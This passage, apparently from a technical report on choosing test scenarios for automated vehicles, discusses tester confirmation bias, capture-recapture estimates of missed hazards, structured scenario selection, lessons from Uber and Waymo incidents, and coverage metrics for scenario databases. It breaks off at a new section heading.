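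Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests can be efficient when people are looking for something rare. Suppose a car fails in 50 of 1,000 scenarios, and a tester predicts 50 failures and gets 40 of them right. If the tester tries one of the predicted failures, the chance that the prediction is wrong is 10 in 50, or 20%. If the tester tries one of the other 950 scenarios, the chance of an unexpected failure is only 10 in 950, or about 1%. Checking the predicted failures is therefore a quick way to learn that the predictions are flawed. But it will never uncover the ten failures the tester didn't expect, which are the ones most likely to reach the road.

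Klayman and Ha's argument is a good defence of running many tests that the system should pass. It is a weaker defence of keeping to what the specification describes, as Teasley and colleagues observed testers doing. Following a lorry through spray is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense, because an automated car should be able to do it. But a tester will leave it out if the specification doesn't mention spray and nothing else brings it to mind. When choosing scenarios, relying too much on the specification is a bigger problem than expecting the car to succeed.

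### Students and professionals

Many participants in these software experiments were students. Teasley, Leventhal and their colleagues used senior and graduate students in computer science to represent advanced testers. In Oulu, more than 80% of the students had less than six months of testing experience. Professionals might know from past failures which cases to try that the specification leaves out.

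Evidence from professionals also supports this, though it is less precise. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, surveyed 60 practitioners, most of whom had worked in testing for at least five years. Asked what share of their test suite was negative tests, 12 said less than 5%, 23 said between 5% and 25%, 17 said more than 25%, and eight didn't know. With four positive tests for every negative one, 20% of tests would be negative, which is within the most common answer. These are people's own estimates, and the survey didn't establish how many negative tests their systems needed.

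In the same survey, 21 practitioners said they usually reused the same test values even when nothing required it. About 87% of respondents considered bias in testing generally a cause for concern, but fewer (70%) thought it influenced their own testing.

Causevic and colleagues ran an experiment in industry in 2013 and found a significant imbalance between positive and negative tests there too. The negative tests were more likely to reveal defects. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of the field, also cites research linking this bias among testers to more defects in finished software.

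It is less clear how much experience helps. Teasley and colleagues found that it reduced the bias somewhat. Calikli and Bener gave software professionals adapted versions of Wason's puzzles and found that experience in development or testing had no effect, but that people with stronger logical reasoning skills were less biased. The results may differ because experience teaches people which unusual cases matter in familiar software without changing how they approach an abstract puzzle. If so, an expert's advantage may shrink when the technology is new.

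### Evidence from AI and driving tests

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence from tests of language models. In its experiment, 20 graduate students tested how well ChatGPT recognised a writer's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each student tested one topic with Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to suggest related concepts, and the other without it. For a test of whether a model can detect online toxicity, for example, Weaver might suggest the spread of misinformation. The students tested the model for 25 minutes, then spent five minutes choosing concepts that deserved more tests.

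Students named 57.6% more concepts with Weaver than without it. The researchers also sorted the concepts into clusters, 41 for feminism and 46 for climate change. Without Weaver, students increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered, and they fell further behind in the number of clusters covered as they named more concepts.

This task is much closer to choosing scenarios than estimating why a car won't start is, because the students had to decide what to test. But choosing from suggestions is easier than inventing concepts, so some of the increase was to be expected. The students found about 11 failures each, with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect a wider range of concepts to reveal more failures in longer sessions, but their experiment was too short to show this.

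*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) reports confirmation bias among people who were looking for a language model's failures. In one example, people should also have tried unbiased sentences about Mormons, to check whether the model was reacting simply to the mention of Mormons. Software testers usually try to confirm that a program works, but these people were trying to confirm that the model had a fault. Looking for failures doesn't prevent the bias, because testers can also become attached to a theory about a failure. The researchers observed people using only one tool, so the study can't show how common the bias is among auditors.

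*Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) argues that the software findings also apply to AI, but it reports no new experiment. A tester who believes an algorithm is accurate may choose inputs likely to confirm that belief. For example, a program that finds names in text might often miss women's names and still score well on a benchmark made up mostly of men's names.

The evidence for driving is weaker. In *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) say that experts are good at identifying difficult or unlikely scenarios but probably can't identify every possible one. They offer this as a reason to build a computer-based method and do not test it. The availability heuristic could produce the pattern they describe, since difficult and unusual scenarios are memorable. If so, experts would be most likely to overlook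 ordinary scenarios, where a learned system can also fail.

Other studies describe what experts produced but have no independent standard for what they should have produced. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) examines an earlier analysis of a driverless vehicle and finds that the experts had started from 14 distinct operational scenarios, but without such a standard, it is unclear whether 14 was enough. In Zhu's workshops, the experts mostly named conditions that could confuse the car's perception. They may have neglected other kinds of problems, or most problems may in fact involve perception. Song and colleagues note that manual selection depends heavily on how the designer interprets the test specification. Designers could therefore follow a positive test strategy, but the study didn't measure whether they did.

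No published experiment seems to have repeated the fault tree study with driving scenarios, although it would be fairly simple to do. Researchers could remove every scenario involving loose objects from a motorway catalogue, show the rest to experienced test engineers and ask what share of crashes it leaves out. They could then check the answers against the share calculated from crash records. The 1978 experiment had no such figure and could only compare people's estimates with those of others who had seen the full tree.

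## Measuring what expert lists leave out

Experts who review a list tend to underestimate what is missing from it, so a test team needs something to compare the list with to measure the gap. The team can ask other people to write a second list, or apply a fixed procedure to a large catalogue of tests and see which ones it selects that the experts didn't. It can also wait for accidents and recalls, then check whether anyone had considered the situations in which they happened.

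### Estimating the total from two lists

Jewell, Spagat and Jewell explain how biologists can estimate the number of fish in a pond without catching them all. The biologists tag a first catch and put it back, then check how many fish in a second catch have tags. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, on wildlife and human populations since the late nineteenth century.

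Hazards can take the place of fish. Suppose one team lists N₁ hazards, another lists N₂, and N₁₂ hazards are on both lists. The true total, N, is unknown. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the first team should find the same share of the second team's hazards as it finds of all hazards:

N₁₂ / N₂ = N₁ / N

Rearranging this gives

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

For lists of 20 and 30 hazards with 15 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. The teams have named 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 different hazards, so about five are missing from both lists. The overlap also gives an estimate of how thorough each team was. The first team found 15 of the second team's 30 hazards, or 50%, and the second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%.

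Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the formula to a British defence project. The Ministry of Defence was paying two companies to compete for a contract to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Both companies worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks that included drawing up the first hazard list. An independent safety auditor compared the two companies' hazards halfway through this phase of the project. A different auditor compared them again at the end, without seeing the first auditor's results.

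| | Halfway, all hazards | Halfway, without optional features | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's list | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's list | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one contractor | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 68 | 47 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 20 | 12 | 1 |

The middle column excludes hazards from optional features that the project later abandoned, so it is the fairer comparison with the final figures. By that count, contractor 1 had found about 67% of the estimated total by the halfway point and contractor 2 had found 49%. By the end, they had found 85% and 87.5%.

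Caseley and colleagues suggest that the companies' analyses had matured, which is plausible, since they had more time and firmer designs. But the estimated total also fell from 68 to 47, below the 56 hazards the companies had already named between them at the halfway point. Chance can't easily explain the drop, since the usual formula gives a standard error of about six for the first estimate and one for the second. The companies may have ruled out some hazards or merged them with others, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard. The estimate therefore depends on how people describe and match hazards, as well as on how many hazards there are.

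### When two descriptions mean the same thing

Some matches in the defence project were easy. One company wrote of the "inadvertent operation" of a device and the other wrote "inadvertently activated". Other matches required more judgment. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" look like the same hazard, but the first covers only harm to the operator's hearing, while the second could also cover noise that reveals a friendly position to an enemy.

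The auditors had the most trouble when one entry on a list corresponded to several on another. Contractor 1 grouped a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. Contractor 2 wrote only "human error". An auditor could count this as one match, as three matches or as one match and two omissions, and the choice would change the estimate.

Some hazards appeared on only one company's list. Only contractor 1 listed excessive vibration, and only contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. Both are ordinary hazards that experienced safety engineers would recognise at once, yet each company missed one. The ministry later told the winning company about some of its possible omissions, which probably helped the company more than the estimated total did.

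If an auditor fails to recognise a match, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. If the second auditor had accepted only 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 40 × 41 / 30, or about 55, and the number missed by both would have risen from one to about four. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers estimate how many people have diabetes from several incomplete lists and miss some matches because of errors in people's details. Those researchers know that each entry refers to one person, but auditors have no similar rule for deciding where one hazard ends and the next begins.

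This would be a bigger problem for driving scenarios. Suppose two teams each describe 30 motorway scenarios in words and have 25 in common. The estimated total is 36, so the teams seem to have found nearly everything. If they then turn the same ideas into 200 concrete scenarios each, with particular speeds, gaps and weather, they might have only 20 in common, which would raise the estimate to 2,000. Both calculations are correct, but they count scenarios at different levels of detail, so the teams would have to agree on a level before they start.

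### How far the companies agreed on severity

Matching the lists also allowed Caseley and colleagues to compare the companies' severity ratings. The companies gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 hazards on both final lists, or 66%. Their ratings differed by one level for seven hazards and by two levels for three. For the remaining two hazards, the ratings differed by three levels, meaning one company rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic.

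Different designs explained many of these disagreements. For example, one company used more toxic materials than the other, so the same kind of hazard could do more harm. Agreement was still well below the 90% among the *SAFARI* reviewers, who checked the same finished analyses. When teams work separately on different designs, they can disagree about the facts as well as the rating. Test teams often use severity to decide which scenarios get the most attention, so two companies could list the same hazard and test it very differently.

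### Shared blind spots

Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh gives four conditions for a valid capture-recapture estimate. The population must not change between the two counts, it must be possible to match cases, every case must have the same chance of being on each list, and the lists must be independent. Hazard lists are likely to violate all four conditions.

The third condition causes the most serious error, because some hazards are much easier to think of than others. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding any easy hazard and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team lists 54 easy hazards and 8 hard ones, or 62 in all. The expected overlap is

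60 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 50.2,

so the estimated total is 62 × 62 / 50.2, or about 77. The teams have found about 74 different hazards, and the formula suggests that only three are missing. In fact, 26 are missing.

The same thing happens whenever the two teams find the same hazards easy. Let p be the first team's chance of finding a particular hazard and q the second team's chance. The estimate is then roughly

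N × (average of p × average of q) / (average of p × q).

If p and q are unrelated, the fraction equals one and the estimate is right. If p and q tend to be high for the same hazards, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top and the estimate is too low. A hazard that neither team could have thought of has no effect on the lists or their overlap, so the estimate leaves it out. Capture-recapture would therefore miss the 20 scenarios that all the experts overlooked in the earlier example.

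Caseley and colleagues recognise this problem and give an example. If one team lists 30 hazards and another lists 20, all of them among the first team's 30, the formula gives a total of 30. It gives the same total whether the first team found everything or the second team did a quick job and listed only obvious hazards.

In the defence project, the companies shared a standard, requirements and a main technique. This made it fair to compare them, but it also made them more likely to miss the same hazards, which would make the estimated total too low. Their different designs would have pushed the estimate up, since a hazard that exists in only one design can't be on both lists. The published figures don't show which error was larger. Caseley and colleagues suggest that finding 85% or 86% of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result, but that is a share of the estimated total, so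 it will be too high if the total is too low.

The formula can also give an estimate that is too high, because the teams' lists overlap less when one team is good at finding hazards that the other finds difficult. Two teams with different backgrounds should therefore produce a longer combined list and a more cautious estimate of what is missing.

### Suokas's earlier measurements

Caseley and colleagues compare their results with experiments from the 1980s by Suokas, a researcher at the Technical Research Centre of Finland. Suokas measured reliability by dividing the number of hazards one person or team found by the number all participants found combined. This avoids the assumptions behind capture-recapture, but it leaves out hazards that everyone missed. At the end of the defence project, the two companies' reliability on this measure was 87% and 89%, slightly higher than on the capture-recapture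 measure.

In Suokas's experiments, teams using HAZOP reached 100% reliability for hazards in only one of three studies. When Suokas also counted the events and lasting weaknesses that could lead to accidents, reliability fell to as little as 50%. These events and weaknesses are closer to test scenarios than hazards are, because a tester needs to know how an accident happens. The defence companies' agreement on hazards may therefore be weak evidence that they would have agreed on scenarios.

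A second measure, coverage, compared a method's results only with hazards of the kinds it was designed to find. HAZOP scored 89%, but high coverage doesn't make a list of hazards complete. The same is true of a set of test scenarios.

In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In another, over 40% of the hazards in one part of the system went unidentified. Caseley and colleagues knew of no published evidence that companies had later used Suokas's measures, although any project with two independent teams could calculate reliability with little extra work.

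### Comparing expert plans with a structured selection

Many companies can't afford a second team of experts, but they can compare their plan with existing tests. Tóth and Szalay (2025), in *Minimum Critical Test Scenario Set Selection for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a method for this and tried it on three old test plans from a vehicle testing company. The company's engineers had written the plans mainly from experience, before the method was available. The plans covered closed-track tests that a vehicle has to pass before it goes on public roads.

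Tóth and Szalay collected 1,052 test runs from 19 regulations, standards and consumer-test protocols, including those of Euro NCAP. Each run has its own parameters, so the same scenario can appear several times at different speeds. They then wrote 23 questions for manufacturers. Thirteen of the answers, such as where the vehicle will drive, how fast it will go and whether it can change lanes, help to select tests.

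The answers become a row of 22 numbers, with a one for each feature the vehicle has and a zero for each it lacks. Every test run gets a similar row, which shows the features it is relevant to. The method compares the two rows using weighted cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ wqr / √(Σ wq² × Σ wr²)

Here q is a number from the vehicle's row, r is the matching number from the test run's row, w is the feature's weight, and the sums cover all 22 features. The similarity is one if the rows are identical and zero if they have no features in common.

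This shortened example uses four features. Tóth and Szalay give motorway driving a weight of 0.33, and lane keeping, lane changing and turning a weight of 1 each. A car that drives on motorways, keeps its lane and changes lanes, but can't turn at junctions, has the row 1, 1, 1, 0. A test of lane keeping on a motorway has the row 1, 1, 0, 0, and its similarity to the car's row is 1.33 / √(2.33 × 1.33), or 0.76. A test of lane keeping and turning in a town has the row 0, 1, 0, 1 and a similarity of 0.46. With a cutoff of 0.6, only the first test stays.

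For a car with automated motorway driving and parking, 390 of the 1,052 runs passed this stage. The next stage removes runs that are nearly the same. It describes each run with 11 numbers, such as the car's speed divided by 100, and 1 for daylight or −1 for night. After sorting the runs, it calculates the distance between neighbours:

distance = √Σ (difference between the two runs)²

If the distance between two runs was less than 1, Tóth and Szalay removed one of them. In one pair, the car drove at 100 km/h towards a vehicle moving at 70 km/h in the first run, and at 90 km/h towards one moving at 60 km/h in the second. The distance was √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, so they kept only the faster run. This stage reduced the 390 runs to 76.

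Tóth and Szalay checked the results and found that the method had removed only very similar runs. But two runs that differ only in the car's speed, 30 km/h in one and 120 km/h in the other, are 0.9 apart. The method would treat them as duplicates if they were neighbours after sorting, even though a car needs about 16 times the distance to brake from the higher speed.

### What the old plans had left out

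The table shows how the method's selections compared with the three old plans.

| Vehicle | Tests in the old plan | Old tests that the method also chose | Runs the method chose | Chosen runs that experts judged irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, more complex people mover | 46 | 21 | 65 | 2 |
| Slower, simpler people mover | 25 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| Car with automated motorway driving | 38 | 17 | 76 | 13 |

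The method selected 52 of the 109 tests in the old plans. Some of the other 57 dropped out because the old plans contained many similar tests, so not all of them count as omissions. The two approaches overlapped most on well-defined tests in which a collision was likely.

The method chose 189 runs, and experts judged 21 of them irrelevant. If all 52 matching tests were relevant, the method found about 116 relevant runs that the old plans hadn't used, which is more than the plans contained. The figure is approximate because the engineers had modified many of the standard tests, and Tóth and Szalay sometimes had to match one old test to several runs in the catalogue.

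This is good evidence that plans based on experience can leave out relevant tests, but the engineers may have thought of some of the 116 situations and left them out. They had limited time on the track and may have decided that other runs were more important. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them which runs they had rejected and why. The researchers also didn't run the extra tests, so nobody knows whether the vehicles would have failed any of them.

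The method also still depends on expert judgment. Tóth and Szalay based the weights on it, and people chose the cutoffs and decided which features each of the 1,052 runs was relevant to. Experts then judged whether the selected runs were relevant. The article doesn't report how many experts judged the runs or whether they knew the method had chosen them, which could have made the experts more generous.

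The comparison can only find missing tests that committees have already written down in the catalogue. Tóth and Szalay acknowledge that the catalogue may not include rare situations or extreme weather. If the engineers and the committees both overlooked a loose wheel on the motorway, it would be missing from both the old plan and the new selection, so comparing them would not reveal the gap. The method is therefore most useful for finding known tests that a busy team has forgotten.

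### Using accidents as an outside check

Accidents can reveal situations that are missing from every list. Suokas's third measure, validity, is the share of hazards in accident reports that an analysis had already identified. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP scored 71%, so the analysts had missed the other 29%. Validity is the most convincing of Suokas's measures because accident reports don't depend on which hazards the analysts thought of. But it doesn't count hazards that haven't caused an accident yet, and a system may go out of use before all its hazards have caused one.

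A robotaxi company could calculate a similar figure. It would need its scenario list as it stood before each accident, and someone outside the team would have to decide whether the situation was on it. Companies rarely publish such lists, so outsiders work from official reports, which don't always explain what the developers had assumed. An accident alone doesn't prove that a scenario was missing, because the testers may have included the situation and misjudged the result, or a later software update may have broken something that used to work.

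### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This appears to be a simple case of a missing scenario.

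The NTSB's final report gives a more complicated account. The car's software predicted an object's path from the typical goal of that kind of object and the object's earlier positions. The software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept recognising them as pedestrians.

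In Tempe, the car's software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and classified her as a vehicle. The software then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time it switched, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

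By then, the software could no longer steer around her. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second if necessary. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The developers had thought about people crossing away from a crosswalk, at least enough that the software could sometimes predict it. But the design didn't handle someone crossing there whom the software couldn't classify consistently. This resembles the cyclist touching a bike rack in Zhu's workshops. A tester with "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" on a list could have run that scenario with an ordinary pedestrian dummy and seen the car pass the test.

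Local crash records would not have suggested the scenario either, because they contained no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch of road in ten years. Yet the central reservation had a brick design that looked like a path and signs directing people to the crosswalk, so somebody had evidently expected people to cross there. An expert who visited the site might have noticed this.

### Waymo and school buses

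In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and stay stopped until its red lights go off and its stop arm folds back. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA.

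Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses, but also not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The two rules worked without conflict until August 2025, when Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car set off again. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this behaviour, but no collisions.

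This was a known scenario that the car handled badly. The report doesn't describe the tests Waymo ran before releasing the update, so it's unclear whether the company tested for this fault and missed it. The car would have passed a test that ended once it stopped. To catch the fault, Waymo had to run the test for as long as the bus stayed there and repeat it after changing a part of the software that had no obvious connection to school buses.

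Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of those five may have involved cars that didn't have the fix yet.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software sent a query to a human remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The query was the right one, so if the tests lacked a scenario, it was one where the human gives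 the wrong answer. STPA would prompt analysts to consider that scenario when they look for wrong feedback.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes. By the time NHTSA began this examination, everyone involved had known about the scenario for a year, so listing it was not enough.

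### Floods and closed lanes

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 are harder to classify as either a missing scenario or a poor response. In April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. The developers had clearly considered floods, since the software could recognise one. The fault was that, on faster roads, the car might slow down when it needed to stop.

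Waymo temporarily stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. This made the operational design domain (ODD) smaller, so the cars no longer had to handle that scenario. It also gave Waymo a new scenario to test, in which a flood appears where nobody expected one.

The second case concerns roadworks on motorways. Waymo added motorways to its service after Kusano and colleagues described its scenario library. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise signs for a closed ramp and drove into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its service detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and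 recalled 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo says the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. The second explanation suggests that the earlier changes had not dealt with situations where a car has to choose between a closed lane and a danger in its own lane. This is the best evidence among the 2026 cases that something was missing from the tests, but it is indirect because the report doesn't list the scenarios Waymo ran after the April events.

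The revised software didn't end the problem. In November 2026, days after California barred Waymo's cars from motorways, the company issued two more recalls, one of them over closed motorway lanes, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Neither Sinkewicz nor Rivers explains what the developers had assumed, so these recalls can't yet count as evidence of a missing scenario.

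Whether the earlier roadworks events count as omissions depends on how detailed the list is, as it does when two teams compare lists. If "motorway lane closed for roadworks" is a single entry, Waymo had the scenario after April at the latest and handled it badly in May. If the list has separate entries for a closed ramp, a row of cones, and a row of cones beside another hazard, Waymo may have tested the first and left out the last.

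## Choosing scenarios from recorded driving and deciding when to stop

Waymo learned that its cars could drive into closed motorway lanes after they did so in traffic. In data-driven selection, a test team chooses scenarios from recordings of ordinary driving. These can show the team some unusual situations before its own cars get into trouble, without anyone having to imagine them first. Unlike experts' lists, recordings also provide a count of how often each kind of scenario occurs, which the team can use to estimate how much it has yet to see.

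### From a recording to a test case

The work starts with deciding what to record. *A Survey on Data-Driven Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing* (2022) compares the main sources. Cars fitted with cameras, radar and lidar can record almost anywhere, but a large fleet is expensive, and many companies don't share their recordings. Drones and roadside cameras are cheaper and can be very precise. In highD, the German motorway dataset that de Gelder and Op den Camp used, software read vehicles' positions from drone video with an average error of less than 3 centimetres. But a drone covers only one short stretch of road, and fog or rain can spoil the video, so drones are a poor way to collect cut-ins on wet roads.

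Software then labels simple activities in the recordings, such as changing lane or braking, with their start and end times. It finds a scenario category by searching for a combination of labels, as *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) explains. For a cut-in, it searches for one car keeping its lane while another changes lane and becomes the vehicle directly ahead. Someone still has to check the matches. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation* (2022) reports that a manual check confirmed the software's results, but on a small amount of data. It recommends a larger check because unusual roads or behaviour could still cause errors.

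Engineers next work out how the parameters vary within each category. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Engineers can assume the values follow a known shape, such as a bell curve, and adjust the curve to fit the data. Or they can use kernel density estimation, which means placing a small bump over every recorded value and adding the bumps together. The second approach assumes less about the shape but needs far more data as the number of parameters grows. Some researchers therefore treat the parameters as unrelated.

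That shortcut can badly distort how often dangerous combinations appear in the tests. Suppose 10% of cut-ins leave a gap of less than 10 metres, and 10% involve a car that is at least 30 km/h slower. If the two were unrelated, 1% of cut-ins would have both. But if drivers avoid cutting in so closely when they are much slower, the real share might be 0.1%, and the team would generate ten times as many of these cases as it should. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) points out that engineers need knowledge from outside the recordings to specify such relationships.

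Finally, the team draws concrete values from the distributions and adds a criterion for passing. Replaying the original recording may not be enough. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a gap between two cars in the next lane. One version of a driving system moves into the gap and leaves too little distance, so the test reveals a fault. A more cautious version stays in its own lane, so the same recording no longer tests a lane change. The paper concludes that each version of the system needs its own test cases.

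### What recordings add and what they miss

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) provides some direct evidence that data can lead experts to conditions they had left out. The researchers modelled what affects a lidar sensor, then searched real recordings for scenes that were very unlikely under the model. Experts examined those scenes. Where the problem was a hidden object, they attributed 65 cases to a possible new triggering condition and 56 to chance. For reflections, the figures were 13 and 10. The experts' opinion was the only check on whether a condition was new, but recognising a condition is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

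Recordings are much less useful for studying rare events. Most ordinary driving is uneventful, according to the 2022 survey, and highD contains no collisions in more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. Accident databases contain many dangerous events, but they represent only a small part of the operational design domain (ODD), and the reports often omit details that a tester needs.

Human drivers also prevent many dangers before there is anything to detect. Suppose a driver sees a ball roll out between parked cars and slows down, and the child chasing it stops at the kerb. The recording shows a car slowing for no obvious reason, and the software labels it "braking". An automated car that doesn't recognise the ball as a sign that a child may follow might not slow down. This case contradicts the assumption, pointed out by Neurohr and colleagues, that everything relevant leaves a trace.

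Other gaps come from where and how people record. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues that if observation at a few fixed places isn't representative, the data has to come from customers' own cars. But those cars record only what their sensors detect, so if a sensor misses a dark tyre on the road, the recording shows an empty road. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still describes real-world data as costly and unpredictable, especially for rare and dangerous events.

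### Two kinds of coverage

A team that has extracted thousands of scenarios needs to know what those scenarios cover. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask both whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD and whether the scenario categories account for everything in the recordings.

For the first, they give each scenario tags that describe relevant features of the ODD, and count how many scenarios in each category have each tag:

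tag coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here N is the number of scenarios in one category with one tag, n is the number the team wants for each combination of category and tag, and the sum covers all combinations. Suppose a team has 200 cut-ins on dry roads and 3 on wet roads, and 50 cases of a car braking ahead on dry roads and none on wet roads. If it wants ten of each, the combinations count as 10, 3, 10 and 0, because scenarios beyond the tenth don't add to coverage. Coverage is 23/40, or 57.5%.

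The second question has three measures. Time coverage is the share of the recording during which at least one scenario is under way:

time coverage = Σ min(n, M) / (n × number of moments)

M is the number of scenarios under way at a given moment, and n is normally 1. Actor coverage does the same for road users:

actor coverage = relevant road users in at least one scenario / all relevant road users

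"Relevant" might mean within 50 metres of the car. A vehicle could count as covered because it took part in a scenario when it was far away, so the last measure considers only the moments when each road user is relevant:

actor-over-time coverage = average over relevant road users of (relevant moments in a scenario / all relevant moments)

De Gelder and colleagues applied these measures to highD, using ten scenario categories and 18 tags. All 180 combinations had at least ten scenarios, so tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. But the tags described only the type, position, speed and movement of vehicles, not rain or darkness, so the result isn't evidence that highD covers either condition.

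Time coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either there was no other vehicle or no nearby vehicle fitted any category. Adding a category for driving with nobody ahead would have raised coverage to 100%. The researchers point out that replacing all ten categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would have done the same, although those two categories would be useless for testing. False detections can also raise coverage.

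Actor coverage was more informative. The categories covered every vehicle up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but not every vehicle up to 15 metres ahead. In traffic jams, they left out the car in front of the car ahead. That car can matter a great deal, for instance when another driver cuts in and then brakes for stopped traffic.

Improving one kind of coverage can lower the other. If a team adds rare categories to account for more of the recording, it will probably have too few examples of those categories with each tag. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what coverage score is high enough.

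### Coverage is one measure among several

The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues distinguishes coverage from other measures that are easy to confuse with it. The table shows how four of them apply to cut-ins.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the ODD the scenarios span | Whether there are cut-ins by day, at dusk and at night |
| Completeness | Whether a scenario description contains all the necessary information | A cut-in without the road surface is incomplete if the surface affects braking |
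| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs | highD contains 2,992 cut-ins, or about one every 14 kilometres |
| Criticality | How close a scenario comes to an accident | 2.4 seconds to collision |

"Completeness" has a narrower meaning here than containing every situation that matters. The review also describes work by Glasmacher and colleagues, who use the broader meaning. They call a set of categories complete if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations, but they don't explain what "adequately" means.

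Exposure can affect which scenarios a manufacturer must handle, because UN Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to the review, Nakamura and colleagues treat parameter values as foreseeable if they fall within a range containing 99% of a fitted distribution. For a single parameter of the highD cut-ins, such a range would exclude about 30 real cut-ins.

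A test suite can also cover every category in the wrong proportions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compare a suite with real operating conditions using

distance = ½ Σ |share in the suite − share on the road|.

The share on the road is an estimate, so they calculate a range. Suppose 40% of the scenarios in a team's suite have wet roads, while 20 of 100 road observations were wet. The team's starting guess for the road was 50%, and it isn't sure whether to give that guess the weight of 2 observations or 50. The estimated share on the road is then between 21% and 30%, and its distance from the suite's share is between 0.10 and 0.19. With 2,000 wet roads in 10,000 observations, the distance is almost exactly 0.20 whichever weight the team chooses, although people still have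 to decide what counts as wet.

### Coverage of combinations

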